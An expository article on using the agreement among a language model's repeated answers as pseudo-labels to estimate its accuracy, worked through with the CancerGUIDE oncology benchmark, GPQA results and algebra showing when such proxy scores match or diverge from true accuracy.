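# Estimating a model's accuracy from the consistency of its answers, and checking the estimate against a small set of human labels

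## What consistency pseudo-labels are and what they are meant to measure

Evaluators normally measure a language model's accuracy by comparing its answers with an answer key that people have prepared. Many practical tasks have no such key. A hospital may have thousands of clinical notes, or a software company thousands of support tickets, with no expert-written answers for any of them. Evaluators can instead build a key from the models' own output by putting the same question to one model many times, or to several models once each, and treating the most common answer as if it were correct. Researchers call these answers pseudo-labels. Producing them takes computing time but no expert time. However, a model can repeat the same wrong answer, so evaluators need to check the resulting score, which they can do with a small set of expert answers.

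The set of human labels is small because expert answers are expensive. *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) used oncologists at $500 an hour to label lung-cancer notes. Each note took 46.5 minutes on average, so a label cost nearly $390. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites CUAD, a collection of 510 contracts that law students annotated and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of about $2 million. A public benchmark (a published set of questions with answers) is often a poor substitute. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) points out that a benchmark rarely matches the task at hand, and that its questions may have leaked into the models' training data, in which case a high score may reflect memory rather than skill.

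### One question, ten samples

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) includes a question about how much a family spends if they order a $10 appetizer and four entrees at $20 each, and tip 20 percent. The food costs $90 and the tip is $18, so the answer is $108. The paper shows three outputs from one model. Two give 108, and the third leaves out the appetizer and gives 96. The outputs differ because the model picks each word partly at random.

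Suppose the model answers ten times and gives 108 seven times, 96 twice and 100 once. The *majority answer* is 108. The *agreement rate*, the share of samples that give the most common answer, is 0.7. Agreement among repeated samples from one model is called *self-consistency*, and agreement among different models is called *cross-model agreement*. If the evaluator has no answer key and uses 108 instead, 108 is the *pseudo-label*. The *gold label* is the answer that qualified people have judged correct, here also 108. Gold labels can be wrong too. In a study by Unell and colleagues, two oncologists labelled 11 notes, and their treatment recommendations matched at an average rate of 0.636.

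Now let seven samples end in 96 and two in 108.

| | Seven samples end in 108 | Seven samples end in 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label | 108 | 108 |
| Pseudo-label | 108 | 96 |
| Agreement rate | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Share of samples that are correct | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Majority answer correct? | yes | no |

In either column, an evaluator without the gold label sees a majority answer with an agreement rate of 0.7 and cannot tell which column it is. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) records the quantities in the last three rows for every question. They are easy to confuse, so it helps to keep them separate.

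The evaluator wants to know the model's *true accuracy*, the share of all cases in the target population that it answers correctly. The target population is usually larger than any test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, separates "benchmark accuracy", on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", on the wider universe of similar questions. True accuracy is a generalized accuracy. According to NIST's summary, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The evaluator must also decide whether a single sample or the majority answer counts as the model's answer, since the two can have very different accuracies.

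The *proxy score* is a model's accuracy computed with pseudo-labels in place of gold labels. In the simplest version, an evaluator marks each of a model's samples against that model's own majority answer. Seven of the ten restaurant samples pass in both columns of the table. Over many questions, the proxy score in this version is the average agreement rate.

### From better answers to an answer key

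Majority voting over samples began as a way to improve a model's answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had several models write out their reasoning 40 times per question and kept only the most common final answer. Their hunch was that different lines of sound reasoning can lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5 percent with a single output to 74.4 percent. The method as they describe it needs a fixed set of possible answers, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, so that a program can count matches.

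The same paper reports that agreement rose and fell with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggests reading low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure. It also proposes using the method to generate training data. Within months, Huang and colleagues drew 32 samples per training question, kept the reasoning that ended in the majority answer, and trained PaLM on it, which raised its GSM8K accuracy with voting from 74.4 to 82.1 percent. They warned that the most consistent answer is "not necessarily a correct answer". More recent work trains the model with the vote as a reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) and *TTVS* (2026), a sample earns 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 if it does not. Agreement has also become a confidence signal in deployed systems, where, according to Ding, engineers use it to decide which questions to pass to a stronger model and when to withhold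 an answer.

Majority answers need to be much more accurate to serve as an answer key than to improve a model's answers. To improve answers, the majority answer only has to be right more often than a single output, and PaLM's was, by almost 18 percentage points on GSM8K. Used as a key to GSM8K, the same majority answers would have been wrong on more than a quarter of the questions. Training can tolerate errors on that scale. *Better, Faster* (2026) compares training on pseudo-labels with training on true answers and finds the pseudo-labels only slightly worse. A test score tolerates fewer errors, because a wrong entry in the key marks every correct sample wrong and every sample that repeats the mistake correct.

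### Level, ranking, single answers

People use proxies for three purposes. A company deciding whether a model is good enough to release needs the right *level*, meaning a proxy score close to true accuracy. A buyer choosing among several models can use scores that are far too high, as long as the *ranking* of the models is correct. A doctor looking at one recommendation needs to know whether that *single answer* is correct.

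Success at one does not carry over to the others. Take three invented models and two invented proxies:

| Model | True accuracy | Proxy P | Proxy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 85% | 73% |
| B | 72% | 88% | 72% |
| C | 74% | 91% | 71% |

Proxy P ranks the models perfectly but overstates each one's accuracy by at least 15 points. Proxy Q's estimates are all within 3 points of the true accuracy, but it rates the worst model highest. A proxy can also estimate a model's accuracy exactly and still misjudge individual answers. Suppose a model gets seven of ten cases right, and a proxy passes seven answers and fails three. If the three it fails are all correct, the model's three errors are among the passes, so the proxy has judged only four of the ten answers correctly, whereas passing all ten would have judged seven correctly.

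Each use therefore has its own metric. For estimates of the accuracy level, researchers often report the root-mean-square error, a typical distance between proxy scores and true accuracies. For rankings, they use Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and does not change if every score rises by 20 points. For single answers, a common choice is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence value than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Unell and colleagues report all three metrics for their oncology benchmark.

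Apartsin and Aperstein aim only to rank models. In their system, a pool of models writes the questions, answers them and scores the answers, and the system weights each judge by how well it agrees with the rest of the panel. The resulting ranking of thirteen models had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the gold ranking. Such a ranking helps someone choose a model, but it doesn't show whether the best of the thirteen is right 90 percent of the time or 60 percent.

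Ranking models by self-consistency alone has a worse record. Ding analysed runs in which members of a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and the smaller gpt-4.1-mini, both now superseded, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The larger model had an average agreement rate of 0.89, and its majority answers were right on 48 percent of the questions. The smaller model had an agreement rate of 0.82 and was right on 52 percent. Ranking by consistency would have put the larger model first, although it was no more accurate. In a later rerun on 48 questions with the model versions pinned, the accuracies were equal and the gap in agreement remained. Agreement also overestimated accuracy by 41 points for the larger model and 30 for the smaller. Within each model, though, questions with higher agreement were somewhat more likely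 to have a correct majority answer, with Spearman correlations of 0.20 and 0.35.

### Why more cases do not cure a bad key

A proxy score can differ from true accuracy because of chance or systematic error. *Variance* measures how much the score would change across different draws of cases or samples. *Bias* is the gap between true accuracy and the value the score would settle at if the evaluator had unlimited cases. The average squared error of the score equals the squared bias plus the variance.

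A 95 percent confidence interval is the usual way to show how much a measured accuracy could be off because of luck in which cases were drawn. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as random draws from a much larger population and gives the standard formula. If a share p of n cases is correct, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of p. For a model that gets 80 of 100 cases right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, so the interval runs from about 72 to 88 percent. The "95 percent" means that if the evaluator repeatedly drew 100 new cases and computed an interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true accuracy. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" that Bowyer and colleagues object to) and breaks down on small samples. If a model gets 20 out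 of 20 right, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that its true accuracy is certain to be 100 percent. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that gives roughly 84 to 100 percent in the same case.

An interval of this kind covers variance and leaves bias out. Imagine a model whose true accuracy is 74 percent, and a proxy whose score settles at 80 because some of its pseudo-labels are wrong. The bias is 6 points. With the proxy score at its long-run value, the arithmetic is as follows:

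| Unlabelled cases | Standard error | 95% interval | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 points | 72.2% to 87.8% | 7.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 79.2% to 80.8% | 6.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 points | 79.9% to 80.1% | 6.0 points |

With 100 cases, the interval is wide enough to include the true value, but with 10,000 it is narrow and excludes it. Adding another 990,000 cases barely improves the estimate.

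Survey researchers call this the big data paradox. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues) examined a Facebook-based survey with about 250,000 responses a week. By the end of May 2021, the survey put vaccine uptake among US adults at 70 percent, when the official figure was 53 percent (Harvard, 2021). *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that the Indian arm of a similar survey had an average error of 37 percent with a median of 25,000 responses, while a designed survey of 2,700 people had an average error of 14 percent. The large surveys' errors came from who answered, and a consistency proxy's errors come from what it counts as correct, but a larger sample fixes neither problem. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu,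 Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about leaderboards that treat model judges as equally reliable when they are not, where extra data can leave the evaluation "more confidently wrong".

Drawing more samples per case has the same limit, because it only brings the majority vote closer to the answer the model would give most often if sampling never stopped, and that answer may be wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the error that arises when this long-run majority is wrong from the error that arises when a finite batch has a different majority. For questions with two possible answers, the paper proves that the chance of a batch departing from the long-run majority is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), where m is the number of samples and ρ is the probability that one sample is correct.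 With ρ at 0.7, the long-run majority is correct, and a pseudo-label from 51 samples is wrong less than 2 percent of the time. With ρ at 0.4, more samples make the pseudo-label less accurate. A single sample is wrong 60 percent of the time, the majority of 11 samples about 75 percent, and the majority of 101 about 98 percent.

We cannot tell from the model's output which of these situations a question is in. A decisive majority for the wrong answer looks the same as one for the right answer, so Wang and colleagues conclude that this bias generally cannot be identified without external labels.

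## Building a proxy benchmark from consistency, step by step

To turn a model's repeated answers into a benchmark, an evaluator has to decide how many times to sample each case and at what temperature, which answers count as the same, whether to use one model or several, how much agreement to require, and what to do with cases that fall below that level. Each choice changes the score. CancerGUIDE, a benchmark by Unell and colleagues, is a useful example because they made all of these choices for a medical task and then compared the results with oncologists' labels.

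The model reads the clinical notes of a patient with non-small cell lung cancer and traces the patient's route through the treatment guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres. The guidelines work like a decision tree, in which each node is a clinical decision and the last node on a route recommends a treatment. Twelve board-certified oncologists and one physician still in specialist training traced the routes of 121 patients, whose notes average nearly 55,000 characters per patient. The resulting gold labels contain 82 different routes and 48 different final treatments, so a model is unlikely to find the right treatment by guessing.

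### How many samples, at what temperature

The temperature setting controls how random a model's choice of each word is. At temperature zero the model always picks the likeliest word, so it gives the same answer every time and its agreement rate is 1, even if the answer is wrong. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) notes that lower temperatures generally raise consistency. An agreement rate of 0.9 therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the temperature.

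No single temperature suits every question. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four models, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 or more temperatures. On questions a model always got right at temperature zero, its accuracy fell as the temperature rose. On the rest, which it always got wrong at zero, its accuracy rose up to some temperature and then fell. For majority voting, *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that the best temperature is often near 1.0 with many samples and lower with few. Unell and colleagues used the default, 1.0.

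Evaluators cannot always choose the temperature. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) tested models as graders of high-school mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models accept a change of temperature only with reasoning switched off, and Google advises against changing it for Gemini 3. A high temperature also does not guarantee varied answers. Four models graded the same student conversations repeatedly at temperature 1, and each model's grades agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.89 to 0.97 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Their kappa with human graders was 0.70 to 0.77, and taking the majority of three, five or seven gradings did not significantly improve on a single one.

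A small number of samples makes a model look more consistent than it is. Suppose a model is evenly split between two answers, so that its long-run agreement rate is 0.5. Two samples match half the time, giving a measured rate of 1, and differ half the time, giving 0.5, so the measured rate averages 0.75. With ten samples the average is 0.62, and with fifty it is 0.56. For yes/no questions, *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) proves that the average overestimate is at most √(1/(2πn)), where n is the number of samples per case.

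Nowak also works out how to divide a fixed budget of B calls to the model. His bound on the error is smallest with √(πB/8) cases and √(8B/π) samples of each. Ten samples of each of 121 notes take 1,210 calls, which this rule would divide into about 55 samples of each of 22 notes. However, the rule is based on the worst case, a model that is nearly split on every question, and applies only to estimating the average agreement rate. Comparing that rate with accuracy as well requires many different cases, so ten samples of each of 121 notes is a reasonable division.

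### What counts as the same answer

The evaluator also needs a rule for when two answers are the same. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) treats two multiple-choice responses as equivalent if they pick the same option, and two mathematics responses as equivalent if their final answers are mathematically equal, even if the reasoning differs. With only four options, though, the agreement rate cannot fall below a quarter, so a rate of 0.5 is less impressive than on a question whose answer is an integer from 0 to 999.

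The order of the options also affects consistency. Ding shuffled the options of 48 science questions, and gpt-4.1-mini's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35 percent of them, compared with 56 percent for gpt-4.1. If an evaluator always shows the options in one order, some of the agreement will come from the model's preference for a position. The evaluator also needs a rule for outputs with no recognisable answer. If three of ten samples have none and the other seven agree, the agreement rate is 0.7 when the three count and 1.0 when they don't. Ding counted such outputs as incorrect.

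Free-text answers are harder to group. One approach is to ask a model whether each of two answers implies the other, and to group them only if both do. Another is to convert each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and group answers whose numbers are close. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares both approaches with groupings made by people, and points out that embeddings measure similarity, which is only a stand-in for having the same meaning. For example, "Operate, then give chemotherapy" and "give chemotherapy, then operate" are similar sentences that recommend different treatments.

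Unell and colleagues avoided model judges here so that the same set of answers would always get the same score. They used two measures. *Treatment match* is the share of the ten runs that end in the most common final treatment. *Path overlap* is the number of nodes that appear in all ten routes, divided by the number that appear in any of them. Path overlap is much stricter. Suppose nine runs pass through the same eight nodes, and the tenth skips a middle node but ends in the same treatment. Treatment match is 1.0, but path overlap is 7/8, or 0.875, below their threshold of 0.9.

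### One model or several

CancerGUIDE includes both kinds of consistency. In the self-consistency version, each model gets its own answer key, made from its majority answers. In the cross-model version, all models share one key, which covers the notes where at least two models settled on exactly the same route.

Using several models can help because one may not share another's quirks, but models also make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models used as judges and found that their errors overlapped so much that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

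The cross-model rule in CancerGUIDE is also loose, because agreement between two of the eight models is enough to create a pseudo-label, even if the other six disagree. Three of the eight are OpenAI's GPT-5 at different levels of reasoning effort, so two settings of one model could determine the answer that all the others are graded against. A stricter evaluator could require agreement between models from different developers, and should in any case have the models answer separately. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* measures agreement after the models have debated. That suits training, but in a benchmark it would be impossible to tell whether the models had reached the same answer independently or influenced one another.

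### The threshold, and the cases below it

The *retained cases* are the cases that receive a pseudo-label because their agreement rate passes the threshold. With ten samples, the rate of treatment match moves in steps of 0.1, so luck strongly affects which cases pass. If the threshold is 0.9 and a rate of exactly 0.9 passes, at least nine samples have to match. A note on which the model would give its main answer 80 percent of the time in the long run then has a 38 percent chance of passing, and a note with a long-run rate of 95 percent has a 9 percent chance of failing. If the rate must be strictly above 0.9, all ten samples have to match, and these chances become 11 percent and 40 percent. Evaluators should therefore state whether a rate equal to the threshold passes.

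A high threshold removes answers that the model gives inconsistently, but not *confident errors*, which are wrong answers whose agreement rate passes the threshold. In tests on four sets of financial questions, *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) found that 60 percent of all wrong answers had a consistency of at least 0.8 across altered versions of the question. Confident errors remained at every threshold from 0.50 to 1.00.

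The error rate among results that pass the same threshold can also differ between models. Ding applied a threshold of 0.8 to the GPQA science questions. For gpt-4.1, 77 percent of the results passed, and 48 percent of those were wrong. When gpt-4.1-mini reasoned step by step, 59 percent passed, and 28 percent of those were wrong.

The last choice is what to do with the cases that fail the threshold. If a model passes the threshold on 40 of 100 cases and matches the pseudo-label on 39 of those 40, scoring the other 60 as wrong gives a proxy score of 39 percent, while dropping them gives 97.5 percent.

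Unell and colleagues scored inconsistent cases as zero in the self-consistency version and dropped them in the cross-model version. A model nearly always matches its own majority answer on consistent cases, so the self-consistency score is close to the share of cases that are consistent. In the cross-model version, dropping inconsistent cases tends to leave the easier ones.

### Six proxies against the oncologists

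The researchers tested eight configurations of six models, all now superseded, and compared six proxies with the oncologists' labels. Four proxies used consistency, with each of the two versions scored by either path overlap or treatment match. The other two used synthetic notes, which a model wrote about an artificial patient to fit a route chosen in advance, and that route served as the answer. The model either filled in a form about the patient and wrote the notes from it (the "structured" variant) or wrote the notes directly (the "unstructured" variant). A filter kept the notes only if the model could recover the intended route or at least pick it over its own wrong prediction.

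The self-consistency proxy based on treatment match gave the paper's main result, a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the gold ranking and a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 0.08. Treatment match worked better than path overlap. The researchers attribute this to path overlap penalizing small detours that barely affect the treatment. Combining models in a cross-model version did not improve the correlation and gave a larger RMSE.

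Structured synthetic notes had the highest correlation, 0.90, but their RMSE was 0.43. A proxy that gave every model a score of zero would have had a lower RMSE, so some of the structured scores must have been far too high. Unstructured notes had a correlation of 0.86 and an RMSE of 0.11. With only eight configurations, these differences in correlation are tiny. Swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking of eight lowers the coefficient by 0.024.

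The table gives each configuration's true accuracy on treatment match, and the correlation between its consistency and its accuracy.

| Configuration | True treatment match | Correlation of consistency with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 0.364 | 0.935 |
| o3 | 0.364 | 0.795 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.355 | 0.129 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.339 | 0.472 |
| o4-mini | 0.339 | 0.491 |
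| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.322 | 0.866 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.298 | 0.923 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.112 | 0.789 |

### What an error of 0.08 is worth

An RMSE of 0.08 is larger than the differences between most of these models. Seven of the eight true scores lie between 0.298 and 0.364, a range of 0.066. An evaluator who ignored the models' answers and gave all eight configurations their average score, 0.31, would also have an RMSE of 0.08.

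That evaluator would need gold labels to know the average, while the proxy came close to the right level without any. But the level of the proxy's scores depends on the threshold. A lower threshold keeps more notes, and since discarded notes count as wrong, no model's score can fall and most will rise. Without gold labels, nobody could have known that a threshold of 0.9 would put the scores near the truth. The RMSE also doesn't show how the error is spread across models. If LLaMA's score were off by 23 points and the other seven were exact, the RMSE would still be 0.08.

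The ranking result holds up better. LLaMA is so far behind that almost any sensible proxy would place it last, which raises the correlation. A proxy that placed LLaMA last and ordered the other seven configurations at random would have an average correlation of 0.33. If the self-consistency proxy placed LLaMA last, its correlation of 0.88 across all eight configurations corresponds to about 0.82 across the other seven, ignoring ties. LLaMA's position therefore explains only part of the result.

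The bigger problem is that the true order of those seven models is uncertain. The best and the worst differ by only eight notes out of 121. Each score has a standard error of about 0.043, so if the models' errors were independent, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 0.06, nearly as large as the gap between the best and the worst. Testing every model on the same notes makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but another 121 patients could easily have produced a different order.

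The gold labels add to the uncertainty. Of the 11 records labelled twice, 4 needed adjudication. Two disputes were about whether the patient's care had followed the guidelines at all, and the researchers excluded those records from the benchmark. One arose from different assumptions about the patient's history, and one from a mistake in staging the tumour. Most of the other records had only one physician's label, and a few mistakes among them would be enough to reorder the seven models.

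### Can consistency pick out the correct answers?

The correlations in the table are relevant to a separate use of consistency, judging single recommendations. For GPT-4.1, accuracy rose with consistency, at a correlation of 0.923. For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation was only 0.129, although the model was the third most accurate of the eight. On path overlap, its correlation was −0.647, so its more consistent routes tended to be less accurate. The correlation also varied with the reasoning setting. GPT-5's was 0.935 with medium reasoning and 0.472 with high.

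Even the high correlations are easy to overinterpret. A correlation above 0.9 would be very hard to reach on single notes, where each answer is either right or wrong, so the figures probably compare average accuracy across levels of consistency. If that average rose in a straight line from 5 percent at the lowest agreement rate to 40 percent at the highest, the correlation would be 1, but most answers with full agreement would still be wrong.

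Unell and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether a given recommendation is correct. They used logistic regression, which combines several signals into one probability. The signals were each model's self-consistency, its agreement with the other models, and its scores on the proxy benchmarks. They trained the classifier on 70 percent of the labelled data and tested it on the rest. The average AUROC was 0.804 (0.800 in the published version). Agreement between models was the most useful signal, and the proxy benchmark scores added little.

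LLaMA raises this result too. The AUROC ranged from 0.703 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.981 for LLaMA, and the researchers say that LLaMA's poor performance makes the classifier's task easier, "arbitrarily inflating" the figure. If 0.804 is the plain average of the eight models, the other seven average 0.78. LLaMA's figure also rests on very few correct answers, because 30 percent of 121 notes is about 36, and a model that is right 11 percent of the time gets about four of those right. When the classifier used only self-consistency, its AUROC for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.582, not far above guessing.

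An AUROC of 0.8 would still be useful for deciding which recommendations a doctor should check first. It is weaker evidence that the classifier's confidence scores are "calibrated", as the researchers describe them, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the scores were calibrated, recommendations with a score of 80 percent would be right 80 percent of the time. The training procedure also gave correct and incorrect answers equal total weight, although fewer than a third of the answers were correct. This tends to push the probabilities too high unless someone adjusts them afterwards.

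The classifier can classify new recommendations without gold labels, but it needed the oncologists' labels for training. The researchers also tried a version without labels, which grouped answers by consistency alone. They compared the two using the F1 score, which combines the share of picked answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are picked. The version without labels scored 0.666, and the trained classifier scored 0.702.

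Unell and colleagues conclude that consistency-based benchmarks are strong in domains where consistency and accuracy are correlated, and that synthetic benchmarks are appealing because they are less sensitive to differences in consistency between models. An evaluator in a new domain has to label some cases to find out whether consistency and accuracy are correlated there. The evaluator also has to check each model separately, since in this one domain consistency tracked accuracy closely for GPT-4.1 and hardly at all for DeepSeek-R1.

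## When the proxy score equals true accuracy

The self-consistency scores in CancerGUIDE were close to the models' true accuracies, but the scoring rule doesn't guarantee this. Simple algebra shows when such a score equals true accuracy, and how the two can match by coincidence.

### If inconsistent cases count as wrong

Under the self-consistency rule of Unell and colleagues, inconsistent cases score zero. The model's majority answer always matches the pseudo-label, so if the evaluator scores that answer, the proxy score equals the share of retained cases, whether or not the answers are correct.

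The proxy score and true accuracy have one part in common, the retained cases that the model gets right:

- proxy score = P(retained and right) + P(retained and wrong)
- true accuracy = P(retained and right) + P(not retained and right)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the bias:

- bias = P(retained and wrong) − P(not retained and right)

Confident errors, the cases that are retained but wrong, raise the score. Correct answers that the model gave too inconsistently to be retained lower it. The score is unbiased only if the two groups are the same size.

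In this example, two invented models answer the same 2,000 cases, which mirror the target population. The evaluator sorts each model's answers into three bands by agreement rate and keeps only the high band. Filling in the "right" columns would take 2,000 gold labels, which a real evaluator would not have.

| Agreement band | Model A: cases | Model A: right | Model B: cases | Model B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
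| High (retained) | 1,200 | 960 (80%) | 1,600 | 1,088 (68%) |
| Middle | 500 | 250 (50%) | 240 | 120 (50%) |
| Low | 300 | 60 (20%) | 160 | 32 (20%) |
| All | 2,000 | 1,270 (63.5%) | 2,000 | 1,240 (62%) |

Model A has a proxy score of 1,200/2,000 = 0.60 and a true accuracy of 0.635. The two are close even though a fifth of the retained answers are wrong, because the 240 confident errors (0.12 of all cases) happen to offset most of the 310 correct answers outside the high band (0.155). The remaining bias is −0.035.

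Model B has 512 confident errors (0.256) and 152 correct answers outside the high band (0.076). Its proxy score is 0.80 and its true accuracy is 0.62, so the bias is +0.18. B's proxy score is 20 points higher than A's, although A is slightly more accurate. The proxy ranks the models incorrectly because their biases differ by 21.5 points; equal biases would have preserved the ranking.

Suppose Model A gets worse and is right on only 890 of its 1,200 high-band cases. Its confident errors rise to 310, the same as the number of correct answers outside the band, and its true accuracy falls to 0.60. The proxy score is still 0.60, so it now equals the true accuracy, but only because the model makes more mistakes. A retained share of 0.60 is compatible with any true accuracy from 0 to 1, because the score doesn't depend on how many answers are correct in any band.

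The same thing happens with real models. Ding reports, for each model on the GPQA science questions, how often the agreement rate reached 0.8, how many of those answers were wrong, and how accurate the majority answers were overall. From these figures one can work out what the proxy score would have been and where its bias comes from:

| Model | Proxy score | Retained and wrong | Not retained and right | True accuracy |
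|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

For gpt-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, the two error terms almost cancel, and the proxy score is off by one point. For gpt-4.1, it is off by 29 points. The proxy scores also put the top three rows in the reverse of their true order. Small differences between rows mean little because the rows come from different groups of students and partly different questions, but the 29-point bias is too large to dismiss for that reason.

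If the evaluator scores single samples instead of the majority answer, then on a retained case with a wrong majority answer, samples that repeat the mistake pass and the occasional correct sample fails. The bias is the share of samples that repeat a wrong majority answer on a retained case, minus the share that are correct but disagree with such an answer, minus the share that are correct on cases outside the retained set. With a threshold of 0.9, at most a tenth of the samples on a retained case can disagree with its majority answer. For Model A, this limits the middle term to at most 0.012, so the bias still depends mainly on the other two terms.

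### If inconsistent cases are dropped

When the evaluator drops the cases that fail the threshold, the proxy score is the share of retained cases on which the model matches the pseudo-label. Its bias splits into two parts:

- label error = P(match, given retained) − P(right, given retained)
- selection = P(right, given retained) − P(right)

The label error comes from mistakes in the answer key. The selection term comes from grading the model on a subset of cases that is usually easier than the full set.

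This rule is useless if the key is each model's own majority answer, because models A and B would then match the key on every retained case and both score 100 percent. The evaluator needs a key from another source, such as other models' answers.

Suppose other models supply a key for Model A's 1,200 high-band cases. The key is wrong on 60 of the 960 cases that A gets right, and it matches A's wrong answer on 40 of the 240 cases that A gets wrong. Model A matches the key 900 + 40 = 940 times and scores 0.783. Its accuracy on the retained cases is 0.80, so the label error is −0.017. The selection term is 0.80 − 0.635 = +0.165, and the total bias is +0.148.

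If experts corrected every mistake in the key, the score would rise to 0.80 and the bias would grow slightly, to +0.165, which is the selection term. An evaluator who checks pseudo-labels only on retained cases can therefore find them highly accurate and still overestimate the model's accuracy by a wide margin.

### When agreement does equal accuracy

If the model's answer frequencies are calibrated, agreement equals true accuracy exactly, with no need for a threshold or luck.

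On a given case, write pₖ for the probability that a sample gives answer k. Two independent samples both give k with probability pₖ², so they agree with probability Σpₖ², the sum over all possible answers. Now take every combination of a case and an answer to which the model gives probability q, and suppose that the answer is right in a share q of those combinations. This has to hold for every value of q. The proof compares what these combinations contribute to agreement and to accuracy:

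1. Each combination adds q × q to the expected number of agreements, because both samples have to give that answer.
2. It adds q to the expected number of correct samples if the answer is right, and nothing if it is wrong. Since a share q of the answers are right, it adds q × q on average.
3. The two contributions are equal for every q, so the totals are equal too. Dividing by the number of cases, the chance that two samples agree equals the expected accuracy of one sample.

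Suppose a model answers ten yes/no questions, and on each it gives one answer 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. If it is calibrated, its more frequent answer is right on seven of the ten. Two samples on the same question agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A single sample is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, which is also 0.58.

The majority answers in this example are right 70 percent of the time, so agreement between two samples would underestimate their accuracy by 12 points. An evaluator who wants the accuracy of majority answers should instead average the agreement rates, which gives 0.7 here. This requires a simpler kind of calibration, in which majority answers with an agreement rate of q are right a fraction q of the time. The agreement rate and pairwise agreement also differ widely in the restaurant example, where the ten samples split seven, two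 and one. The agreement rate is 0.7, but only 22 of the 45 pairs of samples agree, or 49 percent.

The result about pairs requires more than calibration of the majority answer. For example, a model might give three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, where the first is right 60 percent of the time and the third is right the other 40 percent. The agreement rate of 0.6 is then perfectly calibrated, but two samples agree 46 percent of the time, while a single sample is right only 40 percent of the time.

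Even when a model is calibrated, its thresholded score can differ from its true accuracy. If a calibrated model has an agreement rate of 0.8 on every case, 80 percent of its majority answers are right. Its proxy score, however, is zero with a threshold of 0.9 and 100 percent with a threshold of 0.7. The average agreement rate would have given the correct accuracy, but classifying cases only as "consistent" or "inconsistent" discards that information.

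In some tasks the condition holds because of how the gold labels are produced. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) covers predicting, from text alone, which words people stress when they read aloud. Each gold label records what one reader did, so an answer's frequency among readers is also its chance of being right. If pₖ is the share of readers who give answer k, two readers agree with probability Σpₖ², which is at most the highest pₖ and at least its square. On a task with three possible labels, this puts the best achievable accuracy between 63.8 and 79.9 percent, and the best text model reached 68.8 percent. The condition isn't guaranteed when a language model answers medical questions, because the samples come from the model and the gold labels come from an oncologist.

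### Image classifiers that agree as often as they are right

Researchers found the pattern by experiment before they had the theorem. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained pairs of classifiers of the same design on separate parts of a training set and found that each pair agreed on new data about as often as each classifier was right. For example, two classifiers that were each right half the time on a ten-class problem would agree on about half the images. They would agree on only about 28 percent if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, and on every image if their errors were identical. The pattern held for neural networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs, and approximately for decision trees on 92 other tasks, including ones where the classifiers were poor.

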